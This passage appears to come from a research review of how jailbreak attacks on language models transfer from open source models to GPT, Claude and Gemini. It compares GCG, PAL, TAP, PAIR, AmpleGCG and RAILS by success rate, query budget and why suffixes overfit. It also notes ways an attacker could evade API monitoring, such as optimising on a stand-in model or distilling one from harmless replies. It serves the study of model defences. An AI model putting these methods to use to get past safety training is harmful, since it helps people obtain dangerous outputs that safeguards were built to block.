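In both lines, the first bracket is the effect of the text and the second is the effect of access. The first line changes the text before the access, as in the table above. The second line changes the access first, so it requires $D_{\text{token}}$, the success rate of a token-level attack that can query the target. The comparison of GCG with TAP does not provide this number.

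If such an attack succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-4, the second line would assign 85 points to access and 5 to the text. If it succeeded on 10%, the same measured rates would give 10 points to access and 80 to the text. The two lines agree only if feedback from the target helps both kinds of text equally. There is no reason to expect this, because TAP's attacker model can read a refusal and respond to its wording, while a search over tokens needs a number to minimise.

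### Token-level attacks that query the target

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) combines GCG-style token search with query access to the target. It uses the gradients of an open model, Vicuna-7B, to suggest token swaps, and that model's loss to remove the weaker candidates. It then queries the target with the remaining candidates and keeps the one that gives the target the highest probability of beginning its reply with the chosen affirmative phrase.

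The API did not directly return those probabilities for unlikely tokens. Sitawarin and colleagues worked them out using two features that OpenAI then offered, one that listed the five most likely tokens and one that let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. They tested PAL on 50 AdvBench requests, allowed up to 25,000 queries for each, and labelled the replies by hand. Because they followed Mehrotra and colleagues' set-up, there are results for all four combinations of text and access on one version of GPT-3.5.

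| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | Transferred from Vicuna | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 8% (GCG) | 84% (PAL) |
| Prompt-level | 22% (TAP) | 76% (TAP) |

Access to the target accounts for most of the gap, whichever factor is changed first. Changing the text first adds 14 points, and then changing access adds another 54. Changing access first adds 76 points, and then changing the text subtracts 8. The kind of text may therefore have no effect once both attacks can query the target.

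Several differences between the studies favour PAL. Its query limit was more than 60 times TAP's, and a request counted as a success if any reply during the search was clearly harmful. But a simpler version of PAL, limited to 1,500 queries, reached 50%, compared with 8% for transferred suffixes. Sitawarin and colleagues also ran TAP themselves on the later 1106 version of GPT-3.5 and labelled its replies as they had PAL's. PAL succeeded on 74% of requests and TAP on 58%, and PAL's average cost per success was $0.88, about half of TAP's.

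The result is even clearer on Llama 2, an open model that the researchers treated as if it were available only through an API. None of the suffixes or prompts that Mehrotra and colleagues transferred to it from Vicuna worked. When the attacks could query Llama 2, token-level text worked better, with PAL succeeding on 48% of requests and TAP on 4%.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, isolated the effect of access by optimising the text token by token in every attack. Each attack had to make the model output an exact harmful string, a stricter goal than a jailbreak. Suffixes that GCG optimised on Vicuna 13B never worked on Vicuna 7B. When the search could also query the 7B model, with the 13B model still serving as a helper, it succeeded on 38.8% of strings. This is the cleanest available measurement of the effect of access, though an exact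 string is an especially hard goal for a transfer attack, and the search could make about 256,000 queries.

The same method worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model from OpenAI, for 86% of 574 strings, at no more than 20 cents each. For 28% of the strings, the starting text worked without any search, because the model tends to continue repetitions. The helper was a version of Mistral 7B without safety training. A model that doesn't refuse is a poor source for a transfer attack, because a search on it has no refusals to overcome. It can still help narrow the candidates when the search gets its feedback from the target.

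Evidence for GPT-4 is weaker because the most successful attack mixed both kinds of text. In JailbreakBench, a random search guided by the target's token probabilities succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 34% for PAIR and 4% for transferred GCG. But the random search added its tokens to a prompt that people had written, and Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, point out that this template is long and tailored to the model. The 78% therefore doesn't show what a search over tokens could achieve alone. This means the 74-point gap between random search and transferred GCG can't be attributed to access alone, and the 44-point gap between random search and PAIR doesn't show that ordinary language is a disadvantage.

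Unlike PAIR and TAP, these token-level attacks need numerical probabilities from the target. Anthropic's API did not provide them in early 2024, so Sitawarin and colleagues could not have run PAL on Claude. OpenAI changed its API in March 2024 so that the method based on the two features stopped working. According to Hayase and colleagues, attackers could still recover the probabilities as of May 2024, but at a much higher cost. Withholding probabilities therefore defends against query-based token attacks but not against PAIR or TAP. For the same reason, the GPT-3.5 results may overstate what token-level search could do on a model that returns only text.

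### A better source model

The subtraction above uses Vicuna as the source for every attack. This is fair to GCG, but an attacker can also use PAIR or TAP to develop prompts on one proprietary model and send them to another. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this as well. TAP found prompts for 42 of the 50 requests on GPT-4 Turbo. Of these, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 31 on Gemini Pro and 24 on GPT-4, but only six on Claude 3 Opus.

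With GPT-4 Turbo as the source, transferred TAP prompts therefore worked on 68% of all requests to GPT-4o, compared with 40% for prompts from Vicuna and 94% for direct attacks. This divides the 94-point gap into three parts:

- 40 points for replacing a meaningless suffix with ordinary language, with Vicuna as the source for both
- 28 points for developing the prompts on GPT-4 Turbo instead
- 26 points for querying GPT-4o itself

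On GPT-4, the corresponding figures are 14, 34 and 42 points. The benefit of a better source also comes from access, because GCG can't run on GPT-4 Turbo. But this benefit doesn't require access to the final target, so a provider that monitors its own API would not see the search.

Prompts that PAIR found against GPT-4 Turbo transferred to GPT-4 at a higher rate than TAP's, with 18 of 22 working. But PAIR had found fewer prompts, so the ones that transferred covered fewer of the 50 requests than TAP's did. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR succeeds mainly on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model, which would raise its transfer rate without making its prompts better.

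In the 33-model benchmark from 2024, transferred TAP prompts succeeded on 58.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, while direct TAP succeeded on only 36.4%. This seems to contradict the idea that access to the target helps, but a detail in the benchmark's appendix explains much of the difference. The search that produced the transferred prompts used GPT-4 as both the source model and the judge, while direct TAP used Mixtral, a weaker judge.

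TAP's prompts may not have been transferred in this case. The appendix doesn't specify which version of GPT-4 was the source, but Nurlanov and colleagues identify it as GPT-4 Turbo and leave that target out when they list TAP's transfer results. If they are right, the 58.5% was measured on the same model TAP used to develop the prompts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 avoids this problem because it was certainly not the source. The transferred prompts still did better there, by 62.3% to 47.7%, so a better judge and a stronger source can outweigh feedback from the target. On other developers' models, direct TAP did better than transferred TAP, by 38.8% to 31.2% on Gemini Pro and by 7.0% to 1.5% on Claude 1. Transferred GCG also beat transferred TAP on Claude 1, with 12.1%, so ordinary language is not an advantage on every model, at least when the prompts come from GPT-4.

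### Feedback or extra attempts?

An attacker who can query the target learns which changes help, but also gets more attempts. The transfer comparisons above allow one prompt per request, while direct TAP can send hundreds. Some of the points attributed to access may therefore come from the extra attempts.

Nurlanov and colleagues tested token-level transfer with more attempts per request. Their method, RAILS, searches for suffixes on several open models together, without using gradients or querying the final target. They then sent 20 different suffixes per request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. RAILS succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106), 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo.

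RAILS's 22% on GPT-4 Turbo is much higher than the zero out of 50 that Mehrotra and colleagues found for GCG on the same version with one suffix per request. RAILS also used different source models, requests and a different judge, so the difference can't all be attributed to the extra attempts. Its requests came from the 33-model benchmark, in which GCG's transferred suffixes had already reached 22.3% on the full set.

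The figure also seems uncertain, for two reasons. Nurlanov and colleagues tried nine choices of source models, and the best one for GPT-4 Turbo was not the best for the other two targets. The choice that gave 82.9% and 51.2% on those two gave only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. Their transfer rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. If so, 22% means nine successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 37%.

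Even with 20 attempts, a transferred attack lacks TAP's feedback, because the result of one attempt does not affect the next. To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts, a study would have to give both attacks the same number of queries to the same target but use the target's replies in only one of them. None of these studies did that for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Do gradients help where they are available?

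If random swaps work almost as well as gradient-guided ones, GCG gains little from using gradients, and because it needs the model's weights to compute them, it can't use feedback from a proprietary target.

Hofer and colleagues found no advantage in using gradients in their prompt-injection tests. Random swaps worked at least once on about 67% of task pairs, compared with 50% for gradient-guided swaps. They suggest that the loss changes too irregularly from one token to another for the local gradient to be a useful guide. They also cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which gradient methods did worse against agents than random search, reinforcement learning or human attackers.

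RAILS gives a similar result for jailbreaks. Nurlanov and colleagues first removed all of its improvements, leaving a search that swaps tokens at random and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. With 20-token suffixes, about 250,000 evaluations and one final attempt per request, this search succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests to Llama 2, compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG.

Changing how the final suffix is chosen had a much larger effect. The full method saves candidates throughout the search, tries 100 of them on the source model and uses a classifier to find those that produce a harmful reply. With this step and a modified loss, the success rate rose to 78%, even with a single final attempt. Most of the gain appears to come from the selection step, since the version without the modified loss did almost as well. The suffix with the lowest loss is often not the most effective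 one, so following the gradient more closely would not necessarily help.

Sitawarin and colleagues found a larger role for gradients. They ran an improved version of GCG on Llama 2 with and without gradients. After 1,000 steps, it obtained the exact affirmative phrase on 94% of requests with gradients and 78% without them. The original GCG reached 56% with gradients. Much of the improvement over it came from correcting the affirmative target. Llama 2 strongly prefers to begin its reply with a space, and the original code had tried to force it to begin with a word.

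Gradients matter more when queries to the target are scarce. With 25,000 queries, PAL succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama 2, while a version with random swaps and no helper model succeeded on 26%. The improvement came from the helper's gradients and filtering, even though the helper was Vicuna and not the model under attack. Hayase and colleagues, who describe GCG's gradient as a weak signal, also built a version of their attack that needs no helper but uses somewhat more queries.

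A token-level attacker can therefore do without the target's gradients if the target returns probabilities and the budget is large enough. A transferred GCG suffix mainly lacks information about how the target responds. The search can use only the source model's responses, so it cannot distinguish a weakness that the two models share from one that exists only in the source.

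## Why does a suffix fit its source model too closely?

Four features of GCG's search may fit its suffixes more closely to the source model than necessary. The evidence is strongest for the final selection step, in which GCG keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, even though that suffix is often not the most effective. There is also good evidence that the affirmative target contributes, because it rewards suffixes that suit one model's wording. The evidence that long searches overfit is weaker, and tokenisation probably matters least. Even the two best-supported causes explain little of GCG's failure on GPT-4.

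### The lowest loss is a poor guide

GCG adds up the loss over every token of the affirmative target, so a suffix can have a low total loss even when the model is unlikely to produce the first token. Suppose the target phrase has eight tokens. With suffix A, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 5% and each of the other seven tokens 99%, for a total loss of 3.07. With suffix B, it gives all eight tokens 60%, for a loss of 4.09. GCG selects A because its loss is lower, although the model will then begin with "Sure" only one time in 20. With B, the model begins with "Sure" 60% of the time and may then answer in words that differ from the target.

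*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found that some GCG suffixes that failed on Llama 2 had a low total loss but a much higher loss on the first token than on the rest. The later tokens still looked likely because the loss is calculated as if the earlier tokens had already appeared. In a real reply, a first token that begins a refusal leads to more refusal.

They then kept every suffix that GCG had tested during its search and tried them all on the source model. Across 30 requests to Llama 2, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of requests, but at least one suffix worked for 77%. Those requests had an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes each. The 77% figure benefits from the very large number of suffixes tried, though an attacker can try them all on a private copy of the model. GCG had therefore found working suffixes for most requests and then discarded them.

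A suffix may produce the agreeing opening without producing an answer. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested GCG against seven open models. The average success rate was 74.1% when a reply counted as a success if it had no refusal phrase near the start, and 64.3% when GPT-4 judged the replies. On Gemma-7B, the rates were 90% and 63%. Some replies turned into refusals after a few words, and others were incomplete.

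These results concern the source model. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of transfer by changing how the search chooses its final suffix. It replaces GCG's single 500-step search with ten 30-step searches, then continues the four most promising for another 50 steps each. This uses the same 500 steps but leaves 14 finished suffixes to choose from.

One version of the method picked the suffix with the lowest average loss over the 20 training requests. The other first counted the requests with a loss below a set threshold, then gave extra weight to the harder half. Xiao and colleagues added this weight because a request's loss stays above zero even after the attack works on it. GCG can therefore lower the average by further reducing the loss on easy requests while the model still refuses the hard ones.

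With Llama 2 as the source, the lowest-loss suffix succeeded on about 57% of requests, averaged over seven target models. The suffix chosen by the new rule succeeded on about 70%. The rate rose from 54% to 81% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both versions sent one suffix to the targets, so extra tries cannot explain the difference. The new rule still relies on the source model's loss, which suggests that part of the problem is how GCG averages that loss.

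The absolute rates are probably higher than the suffixes alone would achieve, because every prompt also contained a plain-language instruction on how to begin the reply. Xiao and colleagues don't report how well that instruction works alone. They also state, in the caption of their results for a second source model, that the standard deviations are placeholders, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

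### Two hundred suffixes per request

Liao and Sun used the suffixes they had saved to train a language model, AmpleGCG, that writes new ones. It takes a request and produces 200 suffixes in about four seconds. For their tests on API-only models, they collected training examples by running GCG on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models together. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a successor on about 100 times as many suffixes and used a stricter classifier to remove those that had not really worked.

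Both groups tested 50 requests and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked.

| Method | Suffixes per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | GPT-4 (0613) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, lowest loss | 1 | 12% | 0% |
| GCG, suffixes saved during the search | 140 | 56% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 98% | 12% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 200 | 96% | 12% |

When Kumar and colleagues retested AmpleGCG with 200 suffixes, they got almost the same results, 93% on GPT-3.5 and 6% on GPT-4. AmpleGCG-Plus, its successor, succeeded on three more requests out of 50 on GPT-4, which could be chance. Adding "Sure, here is" after the suffix raised AmpleGCG-Plus's rate to 22%, but lowered AmpleGCG's rate with 400 suffixes from 12% to 8%. On GPT-4o, released in May 2024, AmpleGCG succeeded on 16% of requests and AmpleGCG-Plus on 18%.

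Suffixes that transfer to GPT-3.5 are therefore common, but GCG obscures this by keeping only one. On GPT-4, all 200 suffixes failed for nearly every request, and a better selection rule could not have helped with those requests. If each suffix had an independent 1% chance of working, about 87% of requests would succeed. The 6% success rate corresponds to a chance of about 0.03% per suffix, although the real chances are neither equal nor independent.

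The number of tries cannot explain PAIR's lead on GPT-4 either. PAIR did better on this same version even though it normally sends at most 90 prompts per request.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without sending hundreds of suffixes. GCG attacks developed on Llama 2 succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) and 3% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo (1106). Their average success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash was 0.5%.

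### Forcing one exact opening

The affirmative target is one of many ways to begin a helpful answer. If the request is for a bread recipe, the target might be "Sure, here is a recipe for bread". A model that replies "To bake bread, start by mixing flour and water" has complied, but the reply scores poorly under GCG's loss because it doesn't match the target. The search then continues until it finds tokens that produce the exact phrase on the source model. Those tokens may not work on a model that tends to begin its answers differently.

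Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, show that models differ even in formatting. When they asked several open models to begin with a line reading "Step 1", Llama 3 and Gemma put the words in bold after a blank line. Yi-1.5 included the blank line but didn't use bold, and Llama 2 did neither. A loss that covers the whole phrase penalises each of these models for its usual formatting.

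They added a sentence to the prompt telling the model how to begin its reply, so the optimised tokens no longer had to produce the target phrase unaided. They also calculated the loss over only the first few tokens of the phrase, usually two. They call the resulting objective a "guiding" loss, in contrast to GCG's "forcing" loss. They moved the optimised tokens in front of the request as well, but this made little difference when the loss covered the whole phrase.

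Each attack was optimised on 20 HarmBench requests, with Llama-3-8B as the source model, and tested on 200. The HarmBench classifier judged the replies, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Target | GCG | Instruction added | Loss shortened | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.8% | 24.8% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.1% | 10.2% | 88.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 54.0% | 20.3% | 58.8% |
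| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 46.8% | 63.2% | 35.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 5.8% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 13.5% |
| Average | 18.4% | 44.8% | 14.1% | 50.3% |

The average, which weights every target equally, rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. More than half of the gain came from Qwen2 and Vicuna. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rate rose by less than eight points, and individual runs varied by several points.

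The added instruction produced most of the improvement, but it is written in ordinary language, so part of the gain may come from mixing a readable prompt with the optimised tokens. Yang and colleagues did not test the instruction without those tokens, but a similar instruction seldom worked alone in Zou and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The instruction probably helps because it specifies how the response opens, so the optimised tokens only have to prevent a refusal.

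Shortening the loss did not help by itself, but it improved transfer to well-defended models when the prompt also contained the instruction. Transfer to Llama 2 rose from 2.5% when the loss covered the whole phrase to 21% when it covered two tokens, while transfer to Qwen2 stayed at about 87%. This is more direct evidence that matching the later words of the phrase harms transfer, because the prompt contained the same instruction in both cases.

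Strengthening an attack on its source model can also raise transfer without making the attack fit the source any less closely. With Llama 3 as the source, success on Llama 3 rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. The average transfer rate was 58% of the source rate before the changes and 59% after, so both rates rose by about the same factor. With Llama 2 as the source, however, that ratio rose from 40% to 64%, so the new objective seems to have made the attack less specific to its source in that case.

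Attacks on image classifiers show a similar pattern. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives a picture of a cat any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen label, such as "teapot". *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted attacks transferred readily between large classifiers, but targeted attacks made with the methods available at the time seldom did. Targeted attacks transferred much better when they were optimised on several source models together, as Zou and colleagues later did with suffixes.

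GCG resembles a targeted attack on an image classifier because it aims for one exact opening, even though the judge accepts any compliant answer. PAIR has no such phrase to match. The analogy is loose, since a targeted image attack is harder to begin with, having only one acceptable label among hundreds or thousands, but results on Vicuna fit it well. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter version and found that they nearly always worked on larger versions, where any real attempt at the task counted as success. When Hayase and colleagues required an exact string, suffixes from the 13-billion-parameter version never worked on the smaller one.

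### Do long searches overfit?

A machine learning model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples. At first, its error falls on both the training examples and new ones. With further training, the error keeps falling on the training examples but rises on new ones. A suffix search can overfit in the same way, with the source models as the training examples and the target models as the new ones. Early steps may exploit weaknesses that many models share, while later steps can lower the loss further by exploiting quirks of the source models.

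Zou and colleagues saw this pattern when they optimised a suffix on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. During the first half of the search, the loss fell steeply and success on API-only models rose, but in the second half the loss levelled off and success on those models declined. Their main results used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have produced a suffix that transferred better. An attacker cannot tell when transfer peaks without querying a target, although an open model left out of the optimisation could serve as a check.

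This is the most direct evidence of overfitting, but it comes from one plotted run. Hofer and colleagues provide indirect support from prompt injection. Injections optimised for a single pair of tasks did better than universal ones on the source model, Qwen3-4B. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the universal injections did better, with a success rate of 36.0% against 24.7%. The universal injections kept about three quarters of their original success rate, while the single-task injections kept about two fifths. Having to work in many situations seems to have kept the search from relying on details of one case.

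Another measure compares how strongly each token of an attack influences the source and the target. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that the total change in this influence between the two models was about 40% larger for GCG than for PAIR. This is consistent with GCG's tokens having effects specific to the source. But the change would also be large if the suffix had never relied on a weakness the two models share, so the result does not show that the length of the search is the cause.

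*Snare* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which suffixes optimised on an open model stopped working after researchers added a small set of trained weights to that same model. But the added weights were part of a defence, so ordinary changes to a model may weaken suffixes less.

Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because changes that improve transfer often improve results on the source model too. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, suffixes that went through at most 80 steps transferred slightly better than suffixes from a 500-step search (57% against 52.5%), even when the final choice used the lowest average loss. They also did better on Llama 2, the source (55% against 43.7%), where they should have done worse if overfitting were the only problem. Part of the benefit must come from starting several searches, which reduces the risk of getting stuck.

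### When the tokens change on the way

A chat API accepts only text, so the target's tokenizer may not reproduce the tokens that GCG chose. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer merges "cons" and "istent" into the single token "consistent" (*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, 2025).

A model with a different vocabulary might split the same word into "con", "sist" and "ent". The text would be identical, but the model would process three tokens that the search had never tested together. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), ordinary prose usually survives decoding and re-encoding by the same model unchanged. This could give PAIR's prompts a small advantage.

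GCG normally discards candidate suffixes that change when the source model's tokenizer re-encodes them. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found that earlier tools checked only the suffix, so they missed tokens that merge where the suffix meets the request or the surrounding chat format. In 3,000 GCG runs, checking the whole conversation caught about 2% more impossible token sequences and affected 94% of runs.

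The second figure is high because the runs tested 250 candidates each on average, so even if only 2% of candidates are impossible, almost every run will contain a few. The better check, together with other fixes such as correcting misplaced spaces, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some open models. If testers feed tokens directly into the source model, an impossible sequence can appear to work there and then fail everywhere else. This looks like poor transfer, but the suffix would have failed on the source model too if someone had typed it.

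None of this shows that vocabulary differences are a major cause of poor transfer. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on several models that tokenise text completely differently from Vicuna, including GPT-3.5. Hayase and colleagues re-encoded every candidate before sending it to OpenAI's API and noticed no effect on their success rate. But their search could adapt to the re-encoded text, which a finished suffix cannot do. A shared vocabulary is not enough for transfer, since the exact-string suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Vicuna.

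Hofer and colleagues' injections worked far better on the larger Qwen model than on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shared tokenizer may have helped the injections transfer within the Qwen family, but models from one developer usually also have similar designs, training data and safety training.

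## Does transfer depend on how alike the two models are?

Between open models, attacks tend to transfer better when the source and target are alike. But transfer can fail even between closely related models if the attack is weak or the target has strong safety training. Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they can only infer how much similarity matters for attacks on them.

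### Models from the same family

The prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models. The single-task injections succeeded in 24.4% of trials and the universal ones in 29.6% on Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters. The rates were 21.7% and 22.3% on a version of that model that reasons at length before acting. The injections almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity between models, because OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained their models harder to resist injection.

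*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 vision-language models from a single research project, each of which joins an image encoder to an existing language model. The researchers optimised GCG suffixes on two models at a time, then tried them on the other 14 without images. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Suffixes tended to succeed more often when the target shared a language model with the models used for optimisation, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. This pattern comes from plots of three runs, so it is only suggestive.

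Transfer within a family can also fail when safety training plays no part. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used a variant of GCG to find suffixes that make a model answer in German, which no developer forbids. A suffix optimised on Qwen3-1.7B worked on 95% of prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60% of prompts to Qwen3-4B. A suffix optimised on Gemma-2-2B worked on 90% of prompts to that model and 65% of prompts to the older Gemma-1.1-2B, but only 5% of prompts to Gemma-2-9B, a larger model of the same generation.

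For jailbreaks, the target's safety training can matter more than its model family. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) developed suffixes on Llama 3 that worked on 82% of requests to Vicuna 1.5 but 8% of requests to Llama 2. Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the two share most of their training. But Vicuna learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone, while Meta also trained Llama 2 on people's preferences between answers.

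*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports a similar divide. Suffixes transferred inconsistently between open models, and models trained on preferences were especially hard to attack. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) optimised 100 suffixes and found one that worked particularly well across a wide range of requests. They analysed only that suffix, on a single small Qwen model, because suffixes that were both universal and transferable were hard to find.

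### Did Vicuna inherit GPT-3.5's weaknesses?

Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggested that this could explain why the suffixes they optimised on Vicuna worked so well against GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, might pass on weaknesses as well as abilities. In preliminary experiments, Zou and colleagues also had more success against Claude after fine-tuning Llama-based models on Claude 2's output, but they changed what the prompt could contain at the same time.

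Their main results give this idea only limited support. The better of their two Vicuna suffixes worked almost as often on PaLM 2, which had no known role in Vicuna's training, as on GPT-3.5. PaLM 2 gave more replies per prompt, which probably raised the suffix's success rate, but the suffix clearly did not depend on a link to ChatGPT.

Huang and colleagues allow a more direct test because they ran GCG separately on five source models. They optimised 50 suffixes on each model, one for each of 50 AdvBench requests. The first column of figures below shows how often a suffix worked on GPT-3.5 for its own request. The other columns show the success rate of the best of the 50 suffixes when added to all 50 requests.

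| Source model | GPT-3.5, own request | GPT-3.5, best suffix | GPT-4, best suffix | GPT-4o, best suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 8% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 24% | 92% | 0% | 6% |
| Mistral 0.2 | 2% | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna did about as well as three of the other models and much worse than Mistral 0.1, which suggests that distillation had not made it an especially good stand-in for GPT-3.5. The test is imperfect because Mistral's training data may also have included text written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 since the conversations used to train Vicuna. The high figures for the best suffixes are also partly due to selection. The best GCG suffix from Llama 3 worked on 50% of the requests used to choose it, but Huang and colleagues report only 20% on new ones.

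### Measuring likeness from the inside

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similarly models represent text. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Two models' lists can't be compared directly, because they may differ in length and the same position can mean different things in each. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts have similar activations within each model.

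They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded the activations of the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_A$ is the set of all such links in model A and $G_B$ is the set in model B, the similarity is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Suppose the two models share 60 of their 100 neighbours for each prompt. Together they have 140 different neighbours per prompt, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Among the 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the study, similarities above 0.5 were rare.

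They also tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 requests, collecting ten replies from each model to each prompt. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 1. They measured an attack's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten replies, and counted the attack as a success on the target model if the highest score was at least 0.5. For each pair of models, they calculated how well strength on the source predicted success on the target.

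Strength always predicted transfer well when the models were very similar. When they were less similar, it predicted well for some pairs and poorly for others, so a low similarity score doesn't rule out transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of them were versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

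AUROC, the measure of prediction, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that fails. It measures ranking, not how often attacks transfer. If only ten attacks in 1,000 work on the target and those ten are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although 99% of the attacks fail. A source model could therefore rank attacks well for GPT-5 even if almost none of them work on it.

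To test whether likeness causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more alike through distillation. For example, they trained Qwen2.5-14B (the student) on replies from Gemma-2-27B (the teacher) to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in about 5,000 of Qwen's own refusals so that it would still refuse. The similarity between the two rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. GCG suffixes optimised on the student after distillation also transferred better than those optimised before it. The same happened with two other pairs of models from different families.

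This is the best evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, and it supports the idea behind Zou and colleagues' preliminary Claude experiment, but it is incomplete. Fine-tuning changes which attacks are strong on the student, so some of the gain could come from the training rather than from copying that particular teacher. Training another student on a third model's replies would help separate the two. Similarity also rose early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve.

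All the teachers were open models. If the method works on an API-only model, a provider that looks for forbidden requests would be unlikely to notice the preparation, because the attacker would collect only harmless replies.

### Suffixes and the refusal direction

Another explanation is that a suffix transfers when it disrupts a refusal mechanism that many models share. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in open chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

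Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to study which GCG suffixes transfer. Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the activations for a request alone, and $a_s$ the activations for the request with a suffix. They measured three quantities:

- The request's alignment with refusal, $a \cdot v$, which they call refusal connectivity
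- The suffix's push away from refusal, $a \cdot v - a_s \cdot v$
- The orthogonal shift, which is the size of whatever change the suffix makes at right angles to $v$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let $v = (1, 0)$, so that the first number measures refusal. If a request's activation is $(5, 2)$ and adding a suffix changes it to $(1, 5)$, the alignment is 5, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

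Ball and colleagues optimised 100 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, on each of four open models. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Llama-3-70B judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its judgements agreed with 98.65% of them. They used logistic regression to estimate how each quantity related to success, allowing for some requests and suffixes doing better than others overall.

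| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | From Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each figure is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A push one standard deviation stronger therefore multiplies the odds by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. Push strength is the only quantity with a significant positive effect in every column. A larger orthogonal shift raises the odds on some models and lowers them on others. Similarity in meaning between the request used to optimise a suffix and the new request explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

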